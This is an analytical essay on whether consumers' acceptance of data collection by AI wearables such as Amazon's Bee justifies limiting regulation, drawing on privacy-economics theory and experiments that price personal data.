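# Government oversight and market choice in the spread of AI and surveillance technology

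## The exchange of data for services, and the argument that people have accepted it

AI assistants, connected devices, cameras and free online services collect data about their users, and often about other people nearby. Companies use the data to run their services, adapt them to each user, train AI models and choose advertisements. Users mostly go along with this by pressing "agree" or continuing to use the product, though many of them tell pollsters that they dislike the collection. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what this acceptance shows, particularly whether it gives governments a reason not to intervene.

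### A worked example

The Bee Frontier is a recorder with two microphones that a person wears on the wrist or clips to clothing. Amazon introduced it in October 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026) lists the price as $75. Meta advertises a competing $299 pocket device, the Muse Charm, which takes meeting notes and learns its owner's preferences, and the newest Apple Watches have features similar to Bee's, according to TechRadar's *Amazon really wants AI listening wherever you go*.

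Suppose a woman buys a Bee because she keeps forgetting what she has promised people. She presses a button to start it, and a small light shows that it is on. The microphones pick up her voice and those of whoever she is with. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns the sound into text, and Amazon says it then deletes the audio. The text remains. Steve Korshakov, a founding engineer of Bee, said in a conference talk, *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence* (2026), that one wearer usually produces about ten million tokens a year. Language models count text in tokens, each of which is a word or piece of a word. At the usual three-quarters of an English word per token, that is about 20,000 words a day.

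The software works out from these words what the wearer has agreed to do, whom she has to write to and what she meant to buy. Amazon says a feature called Daily Insights also reports trends in how she is feeling and shifts in her relationships. If she connects her email, calendar, photos and the health data on her phone, the software can use those too. Korshakov told his audience that a week of recordings is enough to learn "virtually everything about the person".

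He was explaining why Bee encrypts the material. The key starts on the wearer's phone, which shares it only after checking that the software on Amazon's server matches an entry in a public log, so that nobody can secretly substitute a program that copies the data out. The server then holds the key in protected memory for at most seven days. Amazon says that with this setup neither it nor Bee can open a customer's transcripts unless the customer chooses to share them, and that the customer can delete them at any time. This protection is stronger than what most consumer products have. Buyers still have to take much of it on trust, because at the time of the talk Bee had not yet published the details of the checking method and opened its deployed software only to selected audit firms.

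Under the July 2025 version of its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta keeps audio and transcripts of what people say to the assistant in its camera glasses, along with any background sound, for up to a year. It uses them to improve its products, and trained reviewers listen to some of the recordings after software has changed the pitch of the voice. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported interviews with workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, who described reviewing footage from the glasses that showed people undressing and using the bathroom. A lawsuit followed in California (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*), and Meta disputes its allegations.

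The privacy notice at Bee's web address is Amazon's general one and does not specifically address Bee transcripts. In its *Privacy Notice* (2026), Amazon writes that it is "not in the business of selling our customers' personal information to others", but it shares information with contractors who work for it and releases information when it believes the law requires it. Bee's encryption should limit how much of the woman's conversations Amazon could hand over, but it would not protect them from a demand addressed to the wearer, who holds the key.

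Amazon also says that when it buys or sells a business, customer information is generally one of the assets transferred, but that the earlier privacy promises still apply. Bee's first customers, for example, gave their conversations to a startup that Amazon then bought in July 2025. The OECD's *Amazon Acquires Bee* (2025) lists the purchase in a database of AI incidents and hazards.

Data brokers are another kind of buyer. They buy, combine and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. Under Amazon's notice, they have no obvious way to buy a Bee transcript. But Bee lets wearers send their data to outside services, each with its own terms, and a broker could buy the data from any service whose terms allow the sale.

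In return, the woman gets a more reliable record of her conversations than her own memory. The free plan gives her summaries and keeps them for 14 days. For $11.99 a month, Bee adds full transcripts, unlimited storage, suggested to-dos and links to her other apps, including Amazon's shop. If she turns that link on, the Amazon homepage can recommend products based on things she mentioned aloud, so at least some of what she talked about must reach the shop. Her case therefore differs from the familiar exchange of data for a free service, because she also pays money.

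Amazon presents the shopping link as personalization, which means using data about a person to adapt a service to them. Critics of the industry call it data extraction when a company collects more data than the service needs to work for the user. Both terms can describe the same flow of data. A meeting summary requires a record of the meeting, but the shopping recommendations are an extra, and whether they are a benefit or a drawback depends on whether the wearer wants them.

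### How companies obtain agreement

The legal model behind documents like Amazon's is notice and choice: a firm discloses its practices, and the user agrees or declines. Users can agree without clicking anything. Near the top of its notice, Amazon writes, "By using Amazon Services, you are consenting to the practices described". But Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, says in Dazed's *Welcome to the tech consent crisis* (2026) that consent has to be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable", and that the usual consent screens fail at least a couple of these tests.

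Much depends on the default, which is what happens to people's data if they do nothing. Meta's voice notice sets two defaults for much the same data. On the newer Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses, the company stores voice recordings unless the owner deletes them. On the older Ray-Ban Stories, it stores them only if the owner has opted in to storage, and otherwise deletes each recording as soon as it has processed it. Defaults can also vary by country. In the corresponding sentence of its notice for India, Meta lists text transcripts and related data as stored by default and does not mention audio.

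Under an opt-out rule, collection continues until the person says no, even if they never hear that they have a choice. Meta adopted this rule for visual data from its glasses in September 2026, when it agreed to stop training its AI on the data of any owner who opts out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). The same setting affects whether workers can look at an owner's photos and videos (Bell, 2026, *How to stop Meta training its AI models*).

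### What AI changes

People have been able to carry tape recorders for decades, but a year of taped conversation was of little use because finding anything in it meant listening in real time. Once software has transcribed the audio, the person wearing the recorder, or anyone else who gains access to the text, can search for a friend's name and find what the friend said in March. Deleting the audio protects the speakers' voices but leaves a record of what they said.

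Private facts have also become easier to infer from conversation. Noticing from someone's talk that she is unhappy in her marriage used to take an attentive person with time to spare. A model that writes up meetings can also look for such things, for every customer, with little extra computation. Companies can add new kinds of inference after the purchase, too. Bee released Daily Insights, which offers to track users' moods, after joining Amazon, so early customers bought the device before it had this feature.

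The third change is memory. Older voice assistants handled each request separately. Bee finds patterns across months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health readings, and Korshakov described a system with persistent memory that keeps working while the owner's phone is offline. Memory is a large part of what Bee's subscription sells, since it extends storage from 14 days to unlimited. The longer record makes the assistant more useful to its owner, but an intruder would also learn more from it.

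### The acceptance argument

Many people would see no reason for government to intervene in the woman's purchase. She wanted help with her memory, the company told her what it would do with her words, and she paid. The acceptance argument generalizes from cases like hers to the claim that government should not restrict data collection, because people knowingly accept it in return for services they want. It draws on the economists' defense of voluntary exchange, which holds that two parties trade only when each expects to gain. The argument depends on five premises.

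1. People's choices reflect what they want.
2. The choice is theirs and is not produced by the screen.
3. They could refuse at tolerable cost.
4. The costs fall on those who choose.
5. The state should not overrule a person's choice about the person's own affairs.

The conclusion is that government should stop at punishing fraud and enforcing promises.

Premise 1 is about evidence. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices suggest they want. If the woman tells a pollster that companies know too much about her and then buys and wears a Bee, her stated and revealed preferences conflict. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for people's tendency to express concern about privacy while giving away a great deal of data. A defender of the acceptance argument treats the purchase as the better evidence, because answering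 a pollster costs nothing and the device cost her $75.

That reading depends on premise 2, that the choice was her own. If a customer would have accepted either of Meta's two defaults, her acceptance reveals very little about her view of voice recordings, because she may simply not open settings menus. The premise therefore requires that people would choose in much the same way if the company had arranged the screen differently, or at least that the arrangement does not determine their choice.

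Premise 3 is easy to grant for a wristband that nobody needs, but harder to assess for a phone, a search engine or a program that an employer requires. Helen Hester, a professor at the University of West London whom Dazed also interviewed, argues that platforms have become the infrastructure of social and economic life, so refusing them means losing access to work and friends. A defender can reply that rival products exist and that unhappy customers give companies a reason to offer more. The premise does not require that refusal have no drawbacks, and "tolerable" is a matter of degree.

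Premise 4 involves other people. An externality is a harm or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone who is not party to it. The woman's sister, who tells her about a medical diagnosis over lunch, is a bystander recorded by a device that someone else chose to use. Amazon says that Bee prompts users to get permission from the other people on a call whenever a recording starts. The wearer decides whether to ask, and the sister's legal rights if she is not asked are a separate matter.

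Premise 5 is a claim about the proper limits of the state, so no experiment could settle it. Someone can accept it and still think the woman has made a foolish bargain, because on this view the bargain is hers to make. But the premise covers only her own affairs, so it gives little protection to a choice that harms the sister.

The argument allows that data collection can do harm and that courts have a role. The California suit shows roughly the limits of that role. The original complaint accused Meta of selling its glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. If that is true, Meta broke a promise, and someone who accepts all five premises could want the owners to win. In August 2026 the plaintiffs widened the case to include people who had never bought the glasses but whom the glasses had recorded. These people did not choose the product,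 and a remedy for broken promises to buyers would not obviously cover them.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so an opponent can block it by defeating any one of them. The premise she attacks affects what she can ask for instead. Someone who thinks that the screens lead buyers to choose as they do has a reason to regulate defaults but can leave the devices on sale. Someone who objects on behalf of the sister will not be satisfied by any improvement in what the buyer sees.

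Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, rejects the view that people exchange their data for services. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she describes surveillance capitalism as an economic system in which companies treat human experience as free raw material, collect more data than they need to improve the service, and turn the surplus into predictions of behavior that they sell to other businesses. She argues that those businesses are the real customers and that users are the source of the raw material.

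## The case for leaving the choice to consumers

Richard Posner and George Stigler, both at the University of Chicago, made the economic case behind the acceptance argument between 1978 and 1980, before the commercial internet. Congress had recently passed laws on credit files and government records. Posner and Stigler argued that people who deal with each other voluntarily in competitive markets will reveal about as much information as is worth revealing, and that most privacy laws interfere with this.

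### Posner and Stigler

In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Posner examined one part of privacy, the withholding of information, without trying to define privacy itself. People will spend money or effort to hide some facts that others will spend money or effort to learn. Posner reasoned that if each person owned the facts about herself and could sell them, voluntary exchange would put those facts to their most valuable use. Suppose a shop would gain $5 from knowing a customer's tastes, and she would need at least $2 to make up for the annoyance of revealing them. Both benefit if the shop pays her $3. If she would need at least $6, they won't make a deal, and they shouldn't, because her annoyance would outweigh the shop's gain.

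Posner argued that whether people should own information about themselves depends on the kind of information, where it came from, and transaction costs, meaning the cost of striking the bargain. He gave the example of a magazine that sells its subscriber list to another magazine. Asking every subscriber would cost a lot compared with what the list is worth, and the facts on it are trivial, so he thought the magazine should own that information.

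The subscribers in this example have not accepted anything. Posner relies instead on a judgment that such lists are generally worth more to their buyers than freedom from junk mail is worth to subscribers. This defense differs from the acceptance argument, and it fits a product like Bee badly because a year of transcribed conversation is not trivial, and a company can now ask millions of customers a question for almost nothing, although answering still takes them time.

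Posner compared a person who hides embarrassing facts to a seller who hides the defects of his goods, and saw no economic reason to help either. Stigler made a related argument in *The Law and Economics of Privacy*, a 1980 issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies*. As Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman explain his reasoning in *The Economics of Privacy*, borrowers with good records want to show them, so a lender has reason to suspect the worst of anyone who insists on hiding hers. A law that merely lets borrowers keep quiet will therefore protect few of them, while one that stops lenders from learning the facts does change the outcome, but by making careful borrowers pay for careless ones. According to Hui and Png (2006), in *The Economics of Privacy*, the Chicago economists also expected such restrictions on lenders to hurt low-income borrowers more than wealthy ones.

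More information does not always make a market work better, though. Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman give the example of business schools that refuse to show employers their students' grades. Suppose ability θ runs from 0 to 1, a graduate produces θ at work, and a grade of g takes g/θ in effort, so abler students need less effort for the same grade. Suppose also that studying does nothing except impress employers. If employers see grades, a student of ability θ works for a grade of θ²/2, earns a wage of θ and is left with θ/2 after subtracting the effort. If the school hides grades, everyone earns a wage equal to average ability and nobody makes the effort. Even the ablest student is left with only 1/2 when grades are public, so if average ability is at least 1/2, hiding grades leaves no student worse off and most better off.

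Posner opposed a free market in conversations and wanted the law to confine eavesdropping, as far as possible, to the discovery of illegal activity. He argued that if outsiders could listen in, speakers would choose their words with the outsiders in mind, and talk would become more guarded without telling the listeners much. The woman wearing a Bee takes part in the conversations she records, so she is not an outsider. But a sister who knows that a searchable transcript will exist has the same reason to watch her words, so Posner's own theory gives some support to a rule that protects her.

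The market result also depends on customers understanding what companies do with their data. Acquisti and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Taylor in which sellers use past purchases to decide how much to charge each buyer. If buyers expect this, they change how they shop, and sellers do better by protecting the data than by exploiting it, so no law is necessary. If buyers do not expect it, sellers capture the buyers' gains unless a law stops them.

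Competition matters just as much. Suppose a single seller has no production costs, and buyers value its product at anything from $0 to $1, evenly spread. If the seller knows nothing about individual buyers, it charges 50 cents and half of them buy. Averaged over all potential buyers, the seller earns 25 cents and the buyers gain 12.5 cents. If buyers can sell proof of what the product is worth to them, the seller charges $1 to anyone who stays anonymous, so anonymity is worth nothing and everyone gives it up for free. The seller then charges each buyer exactly what the product is worth to her. Total gains rise from 37.5 to 50 cents, which is efficient, but the seller keeps all of it, even though the buyers owned their data from the start.

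AI assistants do not currently look like that market. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million consumers and found that the major AI providers keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers from one year to the next. Customers are very sensitive to price and tend to switch providers around the time of major model releases. This supports the case for consumer choice on price and quality, but card records cannot show whether anyone left a provider over privacy.

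### What free services are worth

The price of a free service doesn't show how much people value it, but economists can ask for their willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment a person would take to give something up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains why this measures consumer surplus, the value a customer gets beyond what she pays. Suppose a month of Bee's paid plan is worth $30 to the woman. Giving it up would also save her the $11.99 fee, so her surplus is $18.01, and she should accept any payment above that. When the service is free, her surplus is its full value to her.

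In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni used this method on a large scale, including offers to pay people to give up Facebook. In the 2019 version, the median American respondent wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, about $3,600 to go without online maps and about $320 to go without social media. Those three offers were hypothetical, so people may have exaggerated. But even a tenth of the figure for search, about $1,750 a year, is a large sum for something that people get free.

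National accounts mostly leave out these gains. The economist Avinash Collis, who has helped develop a version of gross domestic product that includes the benefits of free goods, calculates that counting Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2004 and 2017.

A defender of the acceptance argument can fairly say that restricting data collection puts a lot at risk, but how much depends on the restriction. The experiments compare having search with having no search, so they don't show how much users would lose if search engines that now store every query had to delete queries after a month. Users would lose the full measured value only if a law closed the search engines. If a law made them delete old queries, users would lose whatever got worse as a result, which could be very little, or a great deal if the stored queries pay for the service.

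### Different tastes

People also disagree about what is private. Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman imagine a healthy man who posts about his exercise but hides that he has just lost his job, and a rich manager who is open about his work but hides a sexually transmitted disease. The economist Hal Varian pointed out in the 1990s that even the same customer may want sellers to know what she likes, so that they make her relevant offers, but not how much she would pay for it.

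Consumers also differ in their behavior. Acquisti (2024) reports in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads* that between 27 percent and nearly half of internet users run ad blockers, depending on the study, while the rest do not. A law that imposed one group's preferences would take something away from the other. *In Defense of Data* (Lenard and Rubin 2010) argues that companies have a commercial reason to provide the privacy their customers want, and that restrictions on data deprive consumers of benefits.

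This is a good argument against bans. A law against inferring people's moods would take Bee's Daily Insights away from wearers who like it. The argument is much weaker against a rule about defaults, because if the feature were off by default, wearers who like it would need only a few seconds to turn it on. Companies impose uniform terms as well. Amazon's privacy notice is the same for customers who care a great deal about their transcripts and those who do not care at all, and neither group can negotiate it.

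### Uses that nobody foresees

Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default. He thought government should intervene only when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and should otherwise deal with problems as they come up. He contrasted this with a precautionary approach, which requires innovators to show first that their products are safe. He argued that if policymakers plan around the worst cases, they will also prevent the best ones, and nobody will notice the loss because the products will never exist.

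Personal data offers some support for this. Acquisti and colleagues mention that researchers have used search records to detect epidemics early and to discover unexpected interactions between drugs, though the people typing the queries had neither purpose in mind. A rule that allowed each query to be used only to answer that search could have prevented both uses.

Customers cannot foresee how their data will be used either, which is a problem for the acceptance argument. Bee's early customers, for example, could not have considered the mood tracking that the company added later. Acquisti argues more generally that the value of data and the harm it can do often become clear only once someone uses it. If regulators know too little to write a rule in advance, a buyer pressing "agree" probably knows too little to make an informed bargain. Thierer can answer that a buyer who dislikes a new feature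 can stop using the product, whereas laws are slow to change. Quitting prevents future recordings but does not protect those the company already holds.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, proposes a middle course in *Selling Your Data without Selling Your Soul*. People would own their personal information, and courts would work out the rules case by case, as they do in other areas of common law. The proposal therefore conflicts with Posner's view that the magazine should own the subscriber list.

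### Punishing harm afterwards

If nobody can predict the harms, the law can make whoever caused them pay after they happen. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, moved toward this approach in the early 2000s. According to Hui and Png, its chairman, Timothy Muris, concluded that obtaining consumers' consent would cost far more than it was worth. He took the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as his model because it generally allows companies to use personal information and concentrates on misuse. But the act also sets some restrictions in advance, such as forbidding credit bureaus to report old bankruptcies, a rule Posner had attacked.

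Penalties can be large. Gilman and Wagman (2023) cite the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 over charges that the company had misled users about their control of their data. Penalties have to be large because companies do not always get caught. Suppose a practice costs a million people $10 each, and the authorities catch one such practice in ten. If the fine equals the $10 million of harm, a company pays $1 million on average. The fine would have to be about $100 million to give the company a reason to take the whole harm into account.

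That calculation holds only if someone can identify the harm and trace it. Acquisti gives the example of the trackers that slow down most websites. The delay on each visit is tiny, so nobody will sue over it, but the total across all users is considerable. Other harms are serious but arrive years later by an unknown route, as when a thief uses details that several companies have held. US courts have also grown skeptical of plaintiffs who feel that a company violated their privacy but cannot put a figure on the injury. Liability works best for harms that resemble ordinary fraud, which are already conceded in the acceptance argument.

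### The case restated for AI assistants

*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (Castro, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for market choice. Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors have included Amazon, Google and Meta, all of which sell the kind of products he discusses.

Castro argues that people face more information and options than they can sort through, so an AI assistant that remembers their habits helps them do what they want. In his view, an assistant adds to a customer's autonomy when it remembers her diet or travel plans and reduces it when it keeps asking permission. He thinks the law should regulate harmful outcomes such as fraud, discrimination and manipulation, not memory or inference themselves.

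He offers six principles. Users should be able to find out when a system is personalizing and what data it uses (transparency), change or delete what it remembers and opt out where appropriate (user control), and take their profiles to a competitor (interoperability and portability). Regulators should pursue demonstrable harms (outcome-focused accountability), avoid rigid rules made in advance (innovation flexibility), and treat ordinary conveniences more lightly than risky uses (proportionality). Writing user control and portability into law would go further than the acceptance argument allows, because companies would have to offer them even if they had never promised to. None of the six principles mentions people recorded by someone else's device, although the accountability principle could cover those who can show harm.

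The report's main empirical claim is that "abstract privacy concerns rarely stop users from adopting tools" that are clearly convenient. The evidence for it is thin. To show that customers expect systems to remember them, Castro cites a trends report from Zendesk, which sells customer service software. To show that people worry but adopt anyway, he cites a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, but that survey is about people's concerns and so supports only the claim that they worry. Another Pew publication offers evidence against his claim. In *Half of Americans have decided not to use a product or service because of privacy concerns* (2020), Andrew Perrin reported that 52 percent of US adults said they had recently done so. People may misremember or flatter themselves when they answer, but their answers bear directly on whether privacy concerns stop adoption.

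The rest of Castro's evidence is historical. Shoppers took up loyalty cards despite warnings about profiling. In the 2000s activists called the radio tags in products "spy chips" and predicted covert tracking, but the tags ended up mostly in warehouses, toll booths and hotel keys. Castro calls this pattern a privacy panic cycle. It is a useful warning against assuming the worst, but the protests may have helped prevent it. His history of the cookie, the small file that lets a website recognize a returning visitor, is less reassuring. A Netscape engineer developed it in 1994 so that online shops could remember what was in a customer's cart. Within a few years advertisers were using it to follow people from site to site, which customers who liked the shopping cart had not chosen.

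Consumers are clearly adopting AI. British consumers now spend more than £1 billion a year on AI products, up from almost nothing in early 2023, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026). Still, Egan and colleagues found that only about 2.9 percent of US consumers paid for at least one major AI service in April 2026. Neither figure shows how privacy affected people's choices. Testing that would require comparing the uptake of similar tools that collect different amounts of data, or the choices of people who are and aren't worried about privacy when offered the same tool. Castro reports no such comparison.

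### What the economics leaves out

Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks his field has encouraged this way of arguing. He says economists took from Posner the idea that privacy means concealing information, and so inferred that people who put their lives online must not want much privacy.

Researchers in other fields define privacy more broadly. The psychologist Irwin Altman described it as a process by which people open themselves to some and close themselves to others. By this definition, a woman who tells a friend a secret loses her privacy only if the friend passes it on. The definition also changes how one reads the evidence. One study treated HIV patients' refusal to let clinics trace them through electronic medical records as a cost of privacy. Acquisti thinks these patients had too little privacy. They did not trust what would happen to their records, and credible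 protection might have led more of them to share.

Acquisti also thinks economists have mostly measured the costs of privacy regulation rather than its benefits. After a privacy law passes, a researcher can quickly measure advertising revenue or venture capital, but the law's benefits may be slow and scattered and leave no trace in company databases. The harms of data collection are hard to add together because they range from wasted seconds to stigma and identity theft, and most are unlikely to happen to any one person. Acquisti worries that policymakers will come to treat anything without a price as unimportant. He notes that the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines referred to "fundamental human rights", while the 2013 revision called privacy a fundamental value.

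Defenders of the market can reasonably reply that if nobody can measure dignity and autonomy, regulators cannot either, while a woman deciding whether to wear a recorder can at least consult her own sense of them. Altman's definition supports their case, because telling an assistant everything is one way of deciding whom to open up to, and a ban would remove that option. Acquisti himself accepts that protecting privacy can make people better or worse off depending on the context, so his critique does not show that any particular law is good.

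He replies that users lack control. They cannot see most of what companies do with their data, the companies design the screens where they make their choices, and he doubts that better information would help them enough. If he is right, the woman cannot reliably judge matters she never sees, such as what a company will do with her transcripts in five years. Nobody has asked her sister what she thinks.

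## How much people value privacy when it has a price

Defenders of the acceptance argument trust what people choose more than what they say. If they are right, researchers should be able to measure how much people value privacy by putting a price on it and watching what they do. Economists have run such experiments since the early 2000s. Most of the prices they have found for a single fact about a person are between a few cents and a few dollars. But some people refuse every offer, and the averages change a lot when researchers ask the same question differently.

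### Ways of asking

The simplest method is a survey. It can cover anything, including protections that nobody sells, but respondents never have to pay the amounts they name. The results can still look exact. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) quotes a 2007 estimate, based on hypothetical comparisons, that protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of data was worth between $30.49 and $44.62 to Americans. It also cites a 2005 survey in which most respondents were concerned about their privacy but only 47 percent would pay anything for it.

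Researchers can give people a reason to be honest about what something is worth to them by having them bid for it. *PRISM-X* (2026) used this method in an experiment on AI models tailored to individual users, though not to study privacy. Each participant stated the most she would pay for a week's subscription to an assistant. If her bid was at least what the service cost the researchers, she could buy it at that cost. Otherwise there was no sale. Suppose a week is worth £4 to her. If she bids £2 and the cost is £3, she misses a bargain. If she bids £6 and the cost is £5, she pays £1 more than the service is worth to her. She does best by bidding £4, because her bid affects whether she can buy but not the price.

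In a purchase experiment, people spend real money at shops that collect different amounts of data. This is closer to ordinary life, but it only puts a limit on how much a person values privacy. If a customer refuses to pay a euro more at the shop that collects less data, her privacy is worth less than a euro to her in that purchase, but the experiment doesn't show how much less. In a choice experiment, people choose between products, usually imaginary ones, that differ in several features at once, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature matters. This method can separate features that real companies sell only as a bundle, but respondents usually don't have to live with their choices.

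Whatever method researchers use, they have to decide whether participants start out with privacy. If participants already have it, the study measures their willingness to accept (WTA), the least they would take to give it up. If they don't, it measures their willingness to pay (WTP), the most they would spend to obtain it.

### Paying to keep data private

The best-known evidence that people will not pay for privacy is a Berlin experiment reported in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, 2012). With a real retailer's consent, the researchers invented two online branches of the company and gave 225 students the chance to buy a DVD from either one. Both branches required a name, a postal address and an email address. The Frankfurt branch also required the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the Cologne branch required only a year of birth and a favorite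 color. The order forms were shown side by side, so they were easy to compare. When Frankfurt was one euro cheaper, 39 of the 42 buyers chose it. When the prices were equal, 15 of the 32 purchases were still from Frankfurt.

The first result suggests that nearly all of these buyers would rather reveal their income than pay a euro to hide it. The second is more surprising, because hiding it was free, and 60 of the 74 buyers in the experiment said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favorite color. But the second result is based on only 32 buyers, so the share of such students who would choose Cologne could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent.

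Beresford and colleagues report that when prices were equal, all 13 Frankfurt buyers who gave a clear rating of the shop's privacy practices were dissatisfied. So were 11 of the 16 Cologne buyers who gave one, which suggests that some of them disliked having to give a DVD shop any personal details.

The students may not have been thinking about privacy when they chose. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes a 2007 experiment at Carnegie Mellon in which shoppers paid about $0.60 extra to buy from a retailer with better privacy practices. The search engine they used displayed a colored four-star privacy rating for each shop. Acquisti and colleagues note that shoppers did not pay extra when the privacy information was less prominent. They add that people also paid more for privacy in a later European study. That study, for the EU's network security agency,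 included a field experiment with more than 2,300 participants but only 139 transactions, according to Threatpost (2012).

People will also pay for a protection if they know exactly what it does. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an online shopping experiment with 610 people. An AI assistant could raise participants' earnings by using their data, but the data might then leak to a pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal. Participants later bid real money for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. On average, they bid more than the label could be expected to save them. Some of the excess may reflect a dislike of financial risk rather than a concern for privacy. Even so, the bids are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody will pay for privacy, although real shops seldom offer customers such a clear guarantee.

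### Being paid to give data up

In most experiments, researchers instead offer to buy personal information, sometimes for very little. Athey, Catalini and colleagues studied thousands of MIT students who were receiving a digital wallet (*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, 2026, first circulated in 2017). They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy, even though students said they cared about privacy.

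This is weaker evidence about the price of privacy than it looks. The addresses belonged to the students' friends, so the experiment shows what students would take for other people's data, not their own. It also tested only one reward, so it doesn't show whether students who gave up the addresses for a pizza would have done so for a slice, or whether those who refused would have agreed for $20.

Lin (2022), in *Valuing intrinsic and instrumental preferences for privacy*, measured the prices people put on their own data and separated two reasons for wanting to protect it. A person may have an intrinsic preference for privacy, meaning she simply dislikes having others know something, or an instrumental one, meaning she expects to lose money once they know it. Let c be the intrinsic cost of sharing a fact, L the loss she expects from how the company will use it, and P the payment offered. She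 shares the fact if P > c + L. For example, if she would want $2 for the intrusion alone and expects a company that knows her income to charge her $1 more, she will disclose her income only for more than $3.

To measure the two parts, Lin first had people fill in a market research survey that included personal questions. They then learned that a smartwatch maker wanted their answers, and they chose whether to share each one. Lin therefore knew the incomes even of people who refused to share them. Each shared answer raised a participant's chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. The cards were worth $33 on average, so each answer earned about 33 cents. For one group, the payment did not depend on what the answers revealed, so their choices measured c. The other group also earned more if they looked wealthy or likely to buy a device, and less if they didn't. The difference between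 the two groups' choices measured L.

The 33 cents raised the share of people who shared their income information from 36 to 56 percent. The average intrinsic price was $0.14 for gender, $1.87 for income and $2.37 for information about children. The average person's total for all nine items was $10.34, but a company would have to offer about $30 to get all nine from nearly everyone. These people had already given the University of Chicago the same information, so the prices are for sharing it with one more recipient and may understate what people would want for disclosing it for the first time.

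People in this group who shared their incomes earned about as much, on average, as the whole group, so Stigler's lender, who suspects the worst of anyone who hides her record, would have learned little from a refusal to share. People with high incomes gained the most from revealing them but also tended to mind revealing them more, and the two effects roughly canceled out. For plans to buy a device, the pattern was closer to what Stigler would have expected, though the evidence was borderline.

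People ask for more money to share material that is more personal. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to share their profile information, posts, likes, lists of friends and followers, and survey answers with researchers and advertisers. The average was $63.90 per item, counting the roughly one-fifth of answers above $100 as $100.

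Participants said which prices on a list they would accept, and the range of prices affected their answers. People whose list ran from $0 to $50 gave valuations 37 to 53 percent lower than people whose list ran from $50 to $100. The lower-priced list also annoyed some participants, and it raised from 15.5 to 21.2 percent the share who named an extremely high figure or refused to sell at any price. Making sharing the default lowered valuations by 14 to 22 percent compared with a default of not sharing.

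### The same trade from both directions

People can put different prices on a favorite color, a friend's address and a list of Facebook contacts without being inconsistent, because these are different kinds of data. A test of consistency has to use the same data, the same amounts of money and similar people, and change only the starting point. Acquisti and colleagues ran such a test at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh.

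Research assistants asked women entering two clothing stores to fill in a short survey and rewarded them with a gift card on the way out. Some received a $10 card and learned that nobody would link their names to what they bought with it. The assistant then offered to exchange it for a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. Other women started with the $12 card and could exchange it for the anonymous $10 one. The cards were within arm's reach, so switching took little effort.

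In economic theory, the least a person would accept to give up some privacy (WTA) can differ a little from the most she would pay to gain it (WTP), because what people will pay for privacy may depend on how well off they are. If u(w, p) is her well-being with wealth w and privacy p, her WTA is the sum that makes u(w + WTA, less privacy) equal to u(w, more privacy), and her WTP is the sum that makes u(w − WTP, more privacy) equal to u(w, less privacy). The gift cards removed this reason for a difference, because every woman chose between u($10, anonymous) and u($12, tracked), whichever card she held first. The two groups should therefore have chosen alike.

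Of the women who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 percent kept it and turned down the extra $2, but only 9.7 percent of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 for anonymity. In two other groups, which chose without holding either card first, 42.2 percent picked the anonymous card when the description sheet listed it first and 26.7 percent when the sheet listed it second, though chance could explain that difference. In a final group, where the anonymous card was also worth more money, 95.7 percent took it, which indicates that the women understood the offer.

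The experiment is famous for its estimate that willingness to accept money for giving up privacy (WTA) was 5.47 times willingness to pay for it (WTP). To compare privacy with other goods, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that women who ended up with the anonymous card valued anonymity at exactly $2 and that the rest valued it at nothing. The average value was then $1.04 in the first group (WTA) and $0.19 in the second (WTP). An earlier review had found an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods.

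That number depends heavily on the assumption behind it. If the women with tracked cards valued anonymity at $1 instead of nothing, the averages would be $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, goes too far in writing that the gap is larger for privacy than for any other good. The large difference between 52 and 10 percent does not depend on any such assumption. Cofone also mentions a survey with a similar pattern, in which most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid behavioral advertising and most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it.

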